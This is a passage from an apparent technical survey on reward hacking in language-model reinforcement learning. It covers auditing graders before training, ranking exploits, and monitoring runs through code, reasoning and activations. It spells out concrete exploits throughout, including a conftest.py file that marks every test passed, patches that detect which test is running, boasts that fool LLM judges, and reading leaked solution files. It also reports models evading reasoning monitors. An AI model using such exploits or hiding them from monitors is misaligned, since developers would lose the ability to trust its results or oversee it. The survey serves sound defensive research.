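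*Rubric Curriculum RL* offers some indirect support. It changes the criteria during training, and its policies kept improving past 1,000 steps, while those trained with other methods leveled off or collapsed within a few hundred. But it also compares rollouts in pairs instead of scoring each one separately, so the changing criteria may not be the main reason for the longer improvement.

The team's theoretical argument is weaker. They call reward hacking inevitable and cite a theorem by Skalse and colleagues, but it shows only that nearly every proxy can be hacked, not that a model will learn to hack it during training. They also cite Rice's theorem, which proves that no single program can decide every question about what other programs do. This rules out a universal checker, but a developer only needs a checker that works for a particular task.

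Some graders don't obviously need rebuilding as the policy improves. An exact comparison of whole numbers is as reliable for a strong policy as for a weak one, if the answer key is right and the policy can't tamper with the checker. The lookup in the report example is nearly as stable, but the judge of the report's prose and a list of known shortcuts are not. Keeping these parts separate lets a developer replace the judge or extend the list without changing the checks that still work.

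## Finding exploits before training

A developer can start looking for exploits before training by asking what would be the easiest way for a policy to earn full reward. The easiest way to pass the Fibonacci tests described earlier is to write a function that returns 55 for the input 10 and returns any other input unchanged. If a report is graded on whether its ten sources exist and how well it reads, the easiest way is to write fluent prose with ten real but irrelevant citations.

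A one-line trick is likelier to turn up by chance during training than one that takes twenty correct steps, so cheap exploits are the ones to look for first, in roughly this order:

1. Write down the cheapest outputs that might earn full reward.
2. List what the policy can read, write and influence.
3. Grade outputs that make no attempt at the task.
4. Fuzz the checker with altered versions of right and wrong outputs.
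5. Have a strong model attack the grader, repair what it finds, and attack again.
6. Measure how often the untrained policy produces each exploit that remains.

### What the policy can read, write and influence

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, an automated auditor that begins by mapping every point where a grader handles something the agent controls. The researchers ran it on ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, and on nine of them it wrote exploits that scored nearly 100% without solving any task.

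They sort the underlying flaws into eight classes. Two of these, weak text matching and gaps in the scoring logic, are ordinary false positives. The other six concern access:

| The policy can | Flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The reference answers are within its reach | An agent copies leaked answers on WebArena, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks |
| Write | It shares files or a running program with the grader, or has more permissions than the task needs | An agent adds a file that changes how the tests run |
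| Influence | The grader runs its output as code, relies on results it could have altered, or passes its text to a judge unfiltered | An answer includes instructions to the judge |

SWE-bench shows how easily a developer can miss an exploit. Its grader runs the project's tests on the policy's patch inside a container, an isolated copy of the system. Before running them, it restores the original test files but leaves any new files in place. PyTest, the program that runs the tests, automatically loads a file called `conftest.py` from the project's main folder, so a policy can add a nine-line version that marks every test as passed. Even excellent tests don't prevent this, because the policy can change files in the container that produces the results.

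A developer can make this list by following one rollout from start to finish and noting every file, process and piece of text that passes from the policy to the grader. The list is very short for a checker that compares two whole numbers, which is one reason such checkers are hard to exploit.

### Grading outputs that make no attempt

The next step is to send the grader outputs that contain no work:

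- **Empty.** If a checker turns a failed extraction into a blank and the answer key also has a blank entry, the two match.
- **Constant.** Answering "no" every time earns whatever share of the references say no.
- **Copied from the prompt.** A summary shares many words with its source, so a copy of the source can score well on a text-similarity measure.
- **A bare claim of success.** "The answer is correct" tests whether a judge takes the policy's word for it.

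For an agent task, the equivalent is to grade the untouched starting state, which should fail. The reference solution should pass.

These tests still expose flaws in recent models. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) asked seven language-model judges to compare answers with a reference, and sent them 14 kinds of worthless answer on 471 math problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model from 2026, accepted a lone opening brace on 85% of the problems but almost never accepted any other worthless answer. A developer who tried only "The answer is correct" would have found nothing wrong with it. The much smaller xVerify-0.5B rejected nearly all the worthless answers, as it had in Huang and colleagues' tests.

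### Fuzzing the checker

Fuzzing means feeding a program many automatically generated inputs to expose its bugs. Xin's audit of math checkers did this with rewritten reference answers. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) adds a second checker. For each kind of task, Ray wrote a loose checker with common bugs and a strict one without them. A program generates altered outputs, each labeled right or wrong in advance, and both checkers grade all of them. An output that the loose checker accepts and the strict one rejects usually points to a specific missing check.

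Ray then added the missing checks to the loose checker one at a time. The tasks were simple arithmetic, short Python functions, and tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as one to schedule a meeting. The percentages are the shares of wrong outputs that the checker still accepted:

| Task | Loosest checker | After each added check |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 83% (takes the first number anywhere) | Marked final answer 23%; no contradictory answers 23%; tight numerical tolerance 0% |
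| Tool calls | 87% (required fields are present) | Right tool 75%; right values 37%; no extra fields 25%; no duplicate fields 12%; no surrounding text 0% |
| Python functions | 55% (accepts printed text as a result) | Returned value only 26%; hidden tests 0% |

One line of code that requires a marked final answer removed most of the false positives in arithmetic. However, how much each check reduces the false positive rate depends on the order in which the checks are added. Ray also added a check on the function's name and a time limit to the Python checker, and neither reduced the rate, because the hidden tests had already brought it to zero. A time limit is still useful because a program that never stops can hold up a training run.

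The zeros are less impressive than they look because Ray planted the bugs and wrote the alterations to trigger them, so the strict checker was bound to do well. A developer who already had a checker known to be right would train with it. In practice the second checker may also have bugs, so someone has to read the cases where the two disagree and decide which is wrong.

Ray also tested existing software. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong outputs, all of which mentioned the right value without marking it as the final answer. The tool-call validator jsonschema accepted none of 80 wrong calls, but it had failed to parse any of them and would presumably have rejected right calls in the same format. Fuzzing therefore needs right outputs as well as wrong ones, and a count of how many the checker could parse.

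Ray tested how a very simple learner would respond to such bugs by letting it choose among fixed answer templates, using only the loose arithmetic checker's reward. Its average reward reached 0.97, while the strict checker accepted only 17% of its answers. Ray didn't train a language model, so the test shows that the reward favors the exploits but not how soon a real policy would find them.

### Having a model attack the tests

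Fuzzing finds only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to generate, but a language model told to cheat can read the task and invent an exploit for it.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) tried this on 49 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The attacking model saw the bug report, the tests its patch had to pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, which it was told not to reproduce. For each task, it proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. One successful patch checked whether either of two specific test functions was running and, if so, behaved differently. Another worked only for the file names that appeared in the test.

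A passing patch isn't necessarily an exploit, so Rajan compared each one with the reference fix, starting with their text. If the text differed, a model wrote a script that ran both patches on 6 to 12 inputs and recorded whether they behaved differently.

| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch | Tasks where one behaves differently from the reference | Tasks where it differs on an input in the bug report |
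|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.6% | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.3% | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the reference | 49.0% | 32.0% | 10.2% |

(The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs.)

The comparison matters most when the attacker isn't shown the reference fix. In that setting, 28 of the 91 passing patches were the reference fix, and some had names like "minimal true fix". When a bug needs only a one-line repair, the real fix can be the easiest way to pass the tests. An audit that counted every passing patch as an exploit would then report a sound task as exploitable. Some fixes may also have come from Sonnet 5.5's training data, since the benchmark is public.

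Even after this check, the 57.8% may include tasks where the passing patch is correct, because two correct fixes can differ on an input that the bug report never mentions. The last column is stricter because it counts only differences on inputs that the bug report describes. The last row is closer to the position of a policy in training, which doesn't normally see the reference fix, although a policy gets far more than three attempts. Across its three runs with the reference fix, Sonnet 5.5 found a differing patch at least once on 35 of the 49 tasks (71%).

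Careful manual repair doesn't remove every exploit. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring tasks before SWE-bench Pro V2 came out, but in a single round of attacks, Sonnet 5.5 still found exploits in 23 of the 100 tasks that Rajan sampled.

Attacks can also miss faults that fuzzing catches. Rajan fuzzed the graders for 40 scientific tasks by corrupting the reference outputs in 780 ways, such as scaling them, shuffling rows or replacing numbers with blanks. Five graders accepted outputs they should have rejected, and none of the attacks had exploited any of these five. One of them checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table, so an output could pass even if all the locations the grader was supposed to verify were missing.

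### Why a repair needs two tests

Once an audit has found an exploit, a model can write a new test to block it. Rajan found that 65 of 105 such tests (61.9%) failed on the reference fix, which is the result that Gupta and Joshi cite. The six faulty tests examined more closely contained ordinary mistakes, including a wrong import path, a repeated argument, and an assertion that required the opposite of the function's documented behavior.

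This is partly because the writer is trying to produce a test that the exploit fails, and a broken test does that by failing every patch, right or wrong. Adding a broken test to a training environment would withhold the reward from correct patches too.

Asking another model whether a test works is not a reliable safeguard. In Rajan's experiments, a judge declared 92 times that a test blocked its exploit. Sixty-one of those verdicts could be checked by running the code, and 31 were right. Of the other 30 tests, 14 rejected the reference fix and 16 accepted both the fix and the exploit. In one version of the repair process, the judge reported that 7 of 8 exploitable tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

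A developer should run each new test on both the reference fix, which must pass, and the exploit, which must fail. This takes little effort and works well at scale. In a public set of rollouts that researchers had used to train a coding agent, Rajan later found 324 fixes that models judged to be wrong, and produced tests meeting both conditions for 290 of them. No person checked the models' judgments.

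### Alternating attack and repair

Blocking one exploit often leaves others. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), three frontier models attacked 1,968 command-line tasks, given only the task descriptions, and found exploits in 323 (16%). One task asks the agent to set up a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions. The attackers passed it by installing empty software packages with the right names, by starting a dummy process with the right name, and by replacing the program that reports the resolutions with one that always prints the expected three. A check that catches one of these exploits may miss the other two.

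Zhong and colleagues used a loop with three agents. A hacker tries to earn the reward without doing the task, a fixer changes the grader to reject the exploit, and a solver attempts the task without exploits. The fixer's change is kept only if the solver still passes. The loop repeats with the new grader until the hacker fails or the budget runs out.

The hacker could read the grader's source code, which a policy in training normally couldn't. The KernelBench tasks reward programs for running faster than a reference program on a graphics processor. The reported speedup is a ratio, so slowing the reference program works as well as speeding up the program being tested. A hacker with the source code noticed this and got a reported speedup of 93,862 times. None of 49 attacks without the code found this exploit, although finding it doesn't strictly require the code.

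The same experiment shows why the loop needs a solver. To save time on KernelBench, the researchers ran the reference solution in place of a solver. The task instructions recommend a standard function for loading custom programs, but the reference doesn't use it, so nobody noticed when the fixer's changes blocked it. The final grader rejected every attack, but it also rejected every honest attempt. After a model relaxed two of the defenses, 98% of honest attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro passed and its attacks still failed. Attacks on the original grader had succeeded 76% of the time.

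The researchers used a proper solver on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a more varied benchmark, and the results were less complete. The success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks fell from 39% to 17%, and the pass rate of honest attempts fell from 76% to 65%. Some tasks can't be repaired by changing the grader. One requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but from inside the container, a file that was overwritten first looks the same as one that was simply deleted.

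Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, begin by moving the grader into a separate sandbox, to which only the files that the task is supposed to produce are copied. Then they run the loop with more safeguards for honest solutions. A reviewer rejects changes that weaken the checks or alter the task, earlier honest solutions must still pass, and a solver with no hints must succeed on a fresh attempt. They hardened 102 Terminal Bench tasks with GPT-5.6-Luna and tested the result with the stronger Claude Opus 5:

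| Grader | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks that succeed, given only the task | Attacks that succeed, given the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| In a separate sandbox | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| After up to 15 rounds of attack and repair | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Separation alone blocked more than half of the attacks from attackers who had only the task description, without hurting honest attempts. It did almost nothing against attackers who could read the code, because they exploited how the grader checks the files it receives. Repeated repair helped against both kinds of attacker, but those with the code still succeeded more than half the time.

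The safeguards helped, since only 71% of honest attempts passed without any of them. Repeating the attacks also helped. When the researchers instead collected up to 15 attacks in advance and made a single repair, between 73% and 83% of attacks with the code succeeded, depending on whether the repair had to pass the safeguards.

BenchJack's results also suggest that separating the agent from the grader should come first. One round of patches stopped nearly all of its original exploits, but when it attacked again, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Those four already separated the agent from the grader and used structured, predictable scoring. Where the two shared a process, new exploits replaced the old ones. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that such flaws require a redesign because patches can't add the missing separation.

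### A trial run in which the model labels its own cheating

Another approach is to search for exploits with a trial training run. The developer adds an instruction to find flaws in the task. Whenever the policy finds an unintended way to earn the reward, it should write "CHEAT:", explain the exploit, and then use it. Because the reward is unchanged, the policy learns to exploit the grader, as it might have anyway, but now the developer can search the rollouts for the label.

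The developer checks which of the labeled exploits work, fixes the grader, and repeats the process until no new ones appear. The real run then starts from the original policy, with the ordinary instructions and the repaired grader. A small bonus for each working exploit and a small penalty for each false alarm might make the search more efficient.

A developer can also give the same instruction without training, which takes much less compute and probably finds many of the same exploits. But the trial run gives the policy practice, so it can reveal exploits that the policy uses clumsily or rarely at first and learns to use well.

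There is hardly any evidence yet on how well this works, and it depends on the policy recognizing what it is doing. Editing a test file takes a deliberate decision that a model can describe, but flattery may not take one. A model can become more flattering without ever reasoning that flattery increases its reward, and it may not recognize a habit it had before training as an exploit. The ordinary reward also gives the policy no reason to keep writing the label, so a lack of labels late in the trial is weak evidence that the exploits are gone. Reading a sample of unlabeled high-scoring rollouts would be a sensible check.

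### Which exploit the policy will find first

An audit may turn up more exploits than anyone has time to fix. Lyu and colleagues propose a way to rank them. Propensity is how often the policy produces an exploit before training has reinforced it. The acceptance rate is how often the grader rewards that exploit. The product of the two is the exploit's exposure, and multiplying it by the number of rollouts in a training step gives the number of times per step that training can be expected to reward it:

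$$\text{expected rewards per step} = N \times p \times a$$

Here $N$ is the number of rollouts, $p$ the propensity and $a$ the acceptance rate. In one of their runs, the judge was a language model that compared math answers with references, and the policy had two main exploits. One was the boast "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct." The other was a sham proof that consisted only of "Correct. This can be proven by applying the following theorems".

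| Exploit | Propensity | Acceptance rate | Rollouts per step | Expected rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boast | 2.13% | 61% | 256 | 3.3 |
| Sham proof | 0.59% | 90% | 256 | 1.4 |

Training rewards the boast more than twice as often as the sham proof, because the policy writes it nearly four times as often. An audit of the judge alone would rank the sham proof as the greater danger, because the judge accepts a larger share of sham proofs than of boasts. The boast took over first, at about step 60. Lyu and colleagues had predicted step 82, with a range from 44 to 153.

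#### How they tested it

The policy in every run was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained with GRPO for 300 steps on math problems with whole-number answers. On its own, it produced any of the 14 kinds of exploit in only 19 of 174,760 rollouts, so even a judge that accepted them all would reward fewer than 0.03 exploits per step. The researchers therefore planted the exploits by fine-tuning the policy on examples of them, varying how common each one was. This let them change an exploit's propensity without changing how often a judge accepted it.

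Of the 36 main runs, 24 covered every combination of four judges, three random seeds, and either hard or easy problems. Nine more used three other judges on hard problems, and three were controls without planted exploits. An exploit counted as having taken over once its share of the policy's test outputs was, for two successive tests, at least 5 percentage points higher than before training.

An exploit took over in 12 of the 36 runs, and the first to take over was always the one with the highest exposure. Predicting from acceptance rate alone would have identified that exploit in 6 of the 12 runs, and predicting from propensity alone in 2. Lyu and colleagues then planted two exploits at a time, in smaller amounts, and chose pairs for which exposure and one of the two simpler measures gave different predictions. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six of these runs.

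This is strong evidence that both factors matter, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. In the 12 main runs, weighting log propensity anywhere from about half to 1.7 times as heavily as log acceptance rate would also have picked every winner. Those runs started from only three policies. The researchers also ran a two-exploit test only if the leading exploit's exposure was at least 1.3 times the next one's, which excluded near ties.

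#### Why it happened only on hard problems

All 12 takeovers occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and none on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times.

The way GRPO computes advantages explains most of this. In the first ten steps, the exploitable judges accepted about a fifth of the rollouts on hard problems and about two thirds on easy ones. A rewarded rollout therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems but only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

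An exploit also has to be accepted more often than the policy's average output. One judge accepted a lone brace on 63% of problems. A policy that writes a brace triples its chance of a reward when judges accept a fifth of all rollouts, but gains nothing when they accept two thirds. Lyu and colleagues tried a second score that subtracts the average acceptance rate from the exploit's, and it distinguished exploits that took over from those that didn't better than exposure did. A developer with prompts of mixed difficulty should therefore calculate exposure on the hard ones, where the policy has most to gain from cheating.

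#### Using the score

Measuring propensity took 4,000 rollouts for each starting policy and set of problems, about 5% of a training run. An exploit that never appears in those rollouts probably has a propensity below 0.075%, so training would reward it fewer than 0.2 times per step. In the main runs, the exploits that took over first had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times before they did. At 0.2 times per step, training would reward an exploit only about 60 times in 300 steps.

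That is somewhat reassuring for short runs but not for long ones, because each reward makes the exploit a little more common. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the lone-brace exploit appeared after about 450 steps without anyone having planted it.

Fixing only the top exploit may achieve little. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the exploit that had previously won, and another took over only 10 and 20 steps later than the first takeover in the original run. The score predicts only which exploit takes over first. Once an exploit fills most of each group, the average acceptance rate rises to match its own, and only an exploit that the judge accepts more often can displace it. In three of the four two-exploit runs where the first exploit to take over had the lower acceptance rate, the other had replaced it by the end of training.

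These results come from one small policy, planted exploits and 14 families of exploit researchers already knew about. A larger policy might find other exploits. The method also needs a way to recognize an exploit in a sample of rollouts, which is easy for a lone brace but much harder for a patch that hides a symptom instead of fixing the cause.

### Why an audit goes out of date

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gave early evidence that more capable agents exploit flawed rewards that weaker agents don't. The paper tested nine flawed proxy rewards across four reinforcement learning environments, and varied the agents' capability through model size, action precision, observation noise and training time. With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned more proxy reward but less true reward.

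With four of the proxies, the true reward dropped sharply once the agents passed some level of ability. An audit that uses only small models below that level could therefore find nothing wrong, even if it fits a trend line through several of them.

Rajan's results show something similar for language models. With the same tasks, tests and instructions, the share of tasks where a patch passed but differed from the reference rose from 22.4% to 57.8% when Sonnet 5.5 replaced Sonnet 4. Rajan concludes that anyone reporting how exploitable a set of tasks is should always name the attacker. The loops have the same limit, since a fixer can block only what its hacker finds. On Terminal Bench, Zhong and colleagues' loop reduced the success rate of human-devised exploits from 50% to 39%, a much smaller improvement than it made against the model's own attacks.

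Giving a weaker attacker the grader's code partly makes up for its lower ability. In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, Opus 5's attacks with access to the code succeeded 63% of the time against graders hardened using a hacker that could read the grader, and 91% of the time against graders hardened using one that could not. Attacking with the strongest model available is still safer, because the policy may become more capable during training.

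Propensities go out of date fastest, because training changes them at every step. In the runs of Lyu and colleagues, the winning exploits collected rewards at 1.2 to 3.4 times the rate their starting exposure implied. A developer can sample a few thousand rollouts from a later version of the policy and recalculate the exposures, provided the new exploits resemble ones the audit can already recognize.

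## Detecting exploits while training runs

Training changes the policy after an audit, so a developer has to keep looking for exploits during the run. The basic sign of an exploit is a training reward that keeps rising while an independent measure of the same behavior stalls or falls. Moya and colleagues proved that the ordinary training record can't supply that measure.

Even with such a measure, the start of an exploit can be hard to date. In their experiments with planted biases, Wang, Hao and colleagues tracked the gap between the reward with and without the planted bonus, and the share of high-scoring outputs that contained the rewarded feature. They dated the start of hacking to the first step where both passed their thresholds, using 12 different pairs of thresholds. The estimates ranged from step 478 to 492 for self-praise on instruction following, but from step 301 to 443 for the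 format bias, which spread slowly.

A gap between two graders isn't proof of an exploit. Zhang's leaky tests gave much more reward than the extended tests but did almost no measurable harm. EleutherAI's account of its experiments, *Investigating reward hacking*, also notes that some gaps between a weak checker and a strict one weren't the intended kind of hack. A gap that widens during training is more worrying than one that was there from the start, but someone still has to read the rollouts where the graders disagree.

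### Building an independent measure

For code, the easiest independent measure is a set of tests that never contributes to the reward and runs outside the policy's container. These tests catch programs that work only on the rewarded tests' inputs, but they miss violations of a requirement that the test writer forgot to include in either set.

Where no such tests exist, a developer can apply a more expensive grader to a sample of rollouts. Both graders should score the same rollouts, because this gives a more precise estimate of the gap between their acceptance rates. Suppose the training grader accepts 60% of outputs and the more expensive one rejects a tenth of those, so the true gap is 6 percentage points. If both graders score the same 400 rollouts, the standard error of the gap is about 1.2 points. If each grader scores a separate sample of 400, the standard error is about 3.5 points,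 and a 6-point gap could be noise.

The more expensive grader must also make different mistakes from the one used in training. OpenAI's user trial of the flattering GPT-4o update did not meet this condition.

People should also read some of the highest-reward rollouts. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by the AI evaluation organization METR, describes looking for runs with unusually high scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. In the three groups of tasks where this turned up cheating, METR then read every run and found far more examples, because many attempts to cheat had failed. When every success earns the same reward, as on most pass/fail tasks, readers have to sample the successes at random instead.

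### How many rollouts to read

If an exploit occurs in 1% of rollouts, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen rollouts contain none is $0.99^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, that has to be 5% or less:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing an exploit that occurs in 1% of rollouts, someone has to read 299 randomly chosen rollouts, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes each. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the exploit's rate, so an exploit that occurs once in a thousand rollouts requires reading about 3,000.

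Reading only rewarded rollouts reduces the number that someone has to read to find an exploit. Suppose an exploit appears in 1% of all rollouts, and the grader accepts 20% of rollouts, including every one that contains the exploit. The exploit then appears in 5% of accepted rollouts, and reading 59 of them gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the reader recognizes the exploit only half the time, the number roughly doubles. These figures also assume that the rollouts are independent. An exploit may work on only a few prompts, so one rollout from each of 300 prompts is a better sample than eight from each of 38.

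### Monitors that read code and actions

A monitor can read far more rollouts than a person can. One kind takes the task and the policy's code, commands or edits as input and scores how likely the rollout is to contain an exploit. The developer picks a threshold, and the monitor flags rollouts that score above it.

Most flags will be wrong if exploits are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 rollouts contain an exploit, and a monitor catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of honest rollouts. It raises 575 flags, of which 80 are correct. The flags are still useful, since 575 rollouts chosen at random would contain only about six exploits. METR used its monitor to select runs for people to review.

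METR also compared its monitor, a prompted Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the search for high scores on the same set of runs. Both methods found the same two cases of reward hacking, the monitor alone found two more, and the search alone found one more. The numbers are small, but these misses help explain why METR considers its counts likely underestimates.

The way code is presented can affect whether these monitors catch an exploit. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model on coding problems that it could pass by replacing the function that runs the tests. Their monitor was a language-model judge with a threshold set to flag 5% of honest outputs. The judge was somewhat more likely to miss exploits in code that had many comments or printed a line saying that all tests had passed, though the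 correlations were weak (−0.12 and −0.04, respectively).

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tests monitors on a wider range of exploits, using 517 human-checked coding rollouts covering 54 exploit categories. It compares rollouts with one another instead of only classifying each one individually.

Comparing outputs across training helps most with exploits that look harmless in a single output. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that reads a training log, compares early outputs with late ones, counts any feature that seems to be spreading, and narrows down when the spread began. The agent could see the prompts, rubrics, outputs and scores, but the researchers didn't tell it which bias they had planted. It found the exploit in all six runs, and its estimates of when the spread began were off by 20 steps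 on average. Two monitors that judged one step at a time missed the exploit in three of the six runs, and seeing the scores didn't help. Each run contained one planted bias, so the experiment didn't measure false alarms on clean runs or performance on several biases at once.

### Monitors that read reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check that reasoning for signs of an exploit. METR tried this with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. OpenAI ran METR's classifier on 2,752 past queries and shared the 15 rollouts with the highest scores, plus 10 chosen at random from the rest. The flagged reasoning discussed reward hacking, so the top flags were reliable, but the test gives little evidence of how many cases the classifier missed.

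A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can miss many exploits. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on rewards that contradicted their instructions. One task asked for an answer within a word limit but rewarded exceeding it. Another asked the model to compare two responses that people liked equally, and rewarded favoring the one from Google's Gemini. The third asked for working code but rewarded programs that passed some tests and failed others. After training, the models hacked 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for models trained on correct rewards. A monitor that read the task and the reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacking rollouts.

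The models mostly reasoned about following the prompt, but then gave answers that would earn a high reward instead. On the word-limit task, they reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote answers up to three times as long. The monitor had no access to the answers, but a line of code that counts words would have flagged every answer over the limit. A developer should therefore monitor outputs as well as reasoning.

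Monitors that read a model's reasoning do better when the model has to reason to carry out the exploit. METR (2025) found that when a model had to reason to use a clue, its reasoning almost always revealed the clue to a monitor. In experiments with leaked answers, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) found in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* that a monitor caught exploits that required a calculation, such as working out 12 from "3x3+3", but did poorly when the answer was given directly.

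Exploits may also become easier to spot in a model's reasoning as training reinforces them. EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, an open model, on examples of coding exploits and searched its reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". Early in training, the reasoning contained none of these words in 62.5% of 56 successful exploits, compared with 16.7% of 192 later. The early exploits looked accidental, so a reasoning monitor would have found little when a warning was most useful.

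Yan and Hewitt propose a way to make the reasoning more informative. They give a language model rollouts with high and low rewards and ask it to describe what behavior earns reward. They keep the description that most helps an untrained model earn reward, then add it to the prompts during training. The policies began to mention the real reward in their reasoning, and the monitor's scores rose by 24 or 42 points, depending on the measure. Developers can also read the description themselves to spot an exploit. But the policy then has a description of how to earn the flawed reward in its prompt, which makes the method risky for anyone who wants to keep the resulting model.

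### Restating the task in an equivalent form

Another test changes a detail that shouldn't matter and checks whether the output still works. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles about trains. The model is given each train's direction and facts about its cars, and must write a rule such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The checker only tests whether the rule gives the right direction for the trains in the puzzle, so a model can pass by listing the answers, such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west".

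To detect when a model lists names instead of finding a rule, the researchers rename every train and car but keep the colors and other properties. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails, so an output that passes the original check and fails the renamed one is a shortcut. The test doesn't require access to the model's reasoning, and it also catches lists written in the form of a rule.

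On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5-nano took 368 shortcuts and GPT-5 took 4. GPT-5-mini took 83 at its highest reasoning setting and none at its lowest. Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to training on verifiable rewards, because the models without it took none. But OLMo-3 32B, which had that training, also took none, while OLMo-3.1, which had more of it, took 13.

A training experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the original checker and the other by its score on the renamed puzzles. The first copy's scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. Then the original score kept climbing while the renamed score leveled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. The second copy showed no gap.

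A developer can apply the same idea to code by changing the test inputs, and to multiple-choice questions by reordering the options. The method detects only shortcuts that depend on the altered detail, so renaming trains would not expose a policy that had replaced the checker itself.

### How early the reasoning earns the reward

Wang, Joshi and colleagues assume that an exploit usually takes less work than the task. They cut off the policy's reasoning at several points, force an immediate answer, and record the average reward at each point. The score is the area under the resulting curve.

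Suppose an honest policy earns rewards of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its reasoning. The area under its curve is about 0.23. A policy that copies a leaked answer might earn 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 1, for an area of about 0.93. The copying policy's written reasoning could be just as long and look just as careful, even though it had the answer from the start.

The researchers flag any output that scores above the original policy's average. They tested this method on policies that had learned to exploit planted flaws, such as a math problem whose ID number was the correct answer. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. In one comparison on math, the method reached nearly 1.0, while a monitor that read the reasoning leveled off near 0.7. On code, the method scored about 0.6 and the monitor scored below 0.1.

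The method can also help find an exploit that nobody has thought of. When only some problems contained the leaked ID, the researchers split the outputs into two groups by score and asked a language model how the groups differed. The model identified the ID, but it didn't when the researchers grouped the outputs by the reasoning monitor's verdicts instead.

The test needs many extra answers per rollout. It works only when the honest solution requires reasoning, because a policy can guess a multiple-choice answer early without exploiting anything. A policy that has learned to keep writing after it has solved the problem will also score high, so developers should recheck the threshold on problems known to be clean. If the original policy already used the exploit, its average is too high to serve as a threshold.

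### Signals from internal activations

A monitor can also read the policy's activations, the numbers the network computes as it produces each token. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one on ordinary data and one on examples of reward hacking. They converted the activations into a smaller set of features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each input with only a few active features. They then trained a simple classifier on these features to tell the two versions apart. The classifier gives each token a probability of reward hacking, and the monitor flags an output if the average across its tokens exceeds 0.5.

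The researchers tested the monitor on model versions it had not encountered in training, which were fine-tuned with 5% to 90% reward-hacking examples. Its F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.95, using GPT-4o's verdicts on the finished answers as the reference. But high F1 scores are easier to reach when exploits are common. If 80% of outputs were exploits, a monitor that flagged every output would score 0.89.

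The signal was strongest early in Llama's reasoning and late in Qwen's, so a monitor that reads only the beginning would work better for Llama than for Qwen. The models learned to hack by imitating examples, and the classifier learned to recognize the version of the model rather than individual exploits. Both conditions differ from monitoring a policy that discovers an exploit during reinforcement learning.

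Wong and colleagues used an activation monitor, trained on data from other tasks, during reinforcement learning. The accuracy of both this monitor and their judge beforehand was a poor guide to their performance during the runs. The monitor's output also affected the reward, which gave the policy an incentive to evade it. A developer who watches the flags without using them in the reward doesn't create that incentive, but should still check the monitor against fresh human labels as the policy changes.

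For rubric rewards, the self-internalization gap is another internal signal, although it tracks progress toward the rubric and not toward good answers.

### Planted loopholes

All these detectors can be wrong about whether an exploit occurred. A developer can avoid that uncertainty by planting a loophole and recording every use of it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) adds a folder containing the reference solution and tests to each of 89 command-line tasks. Software in the container logs any access to those files.

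With no warning in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol opened files with solutions or tests in 34.5% of tasks. The rate fell to 15.9% when the prompt said to avoid unintended solutions, and to zero when it specifically ruled out those files. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them in 47.7% of tasks without a warning, 59.8% with the general warning, and 16.3% when told not to read the folder containing them. Half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of a run.

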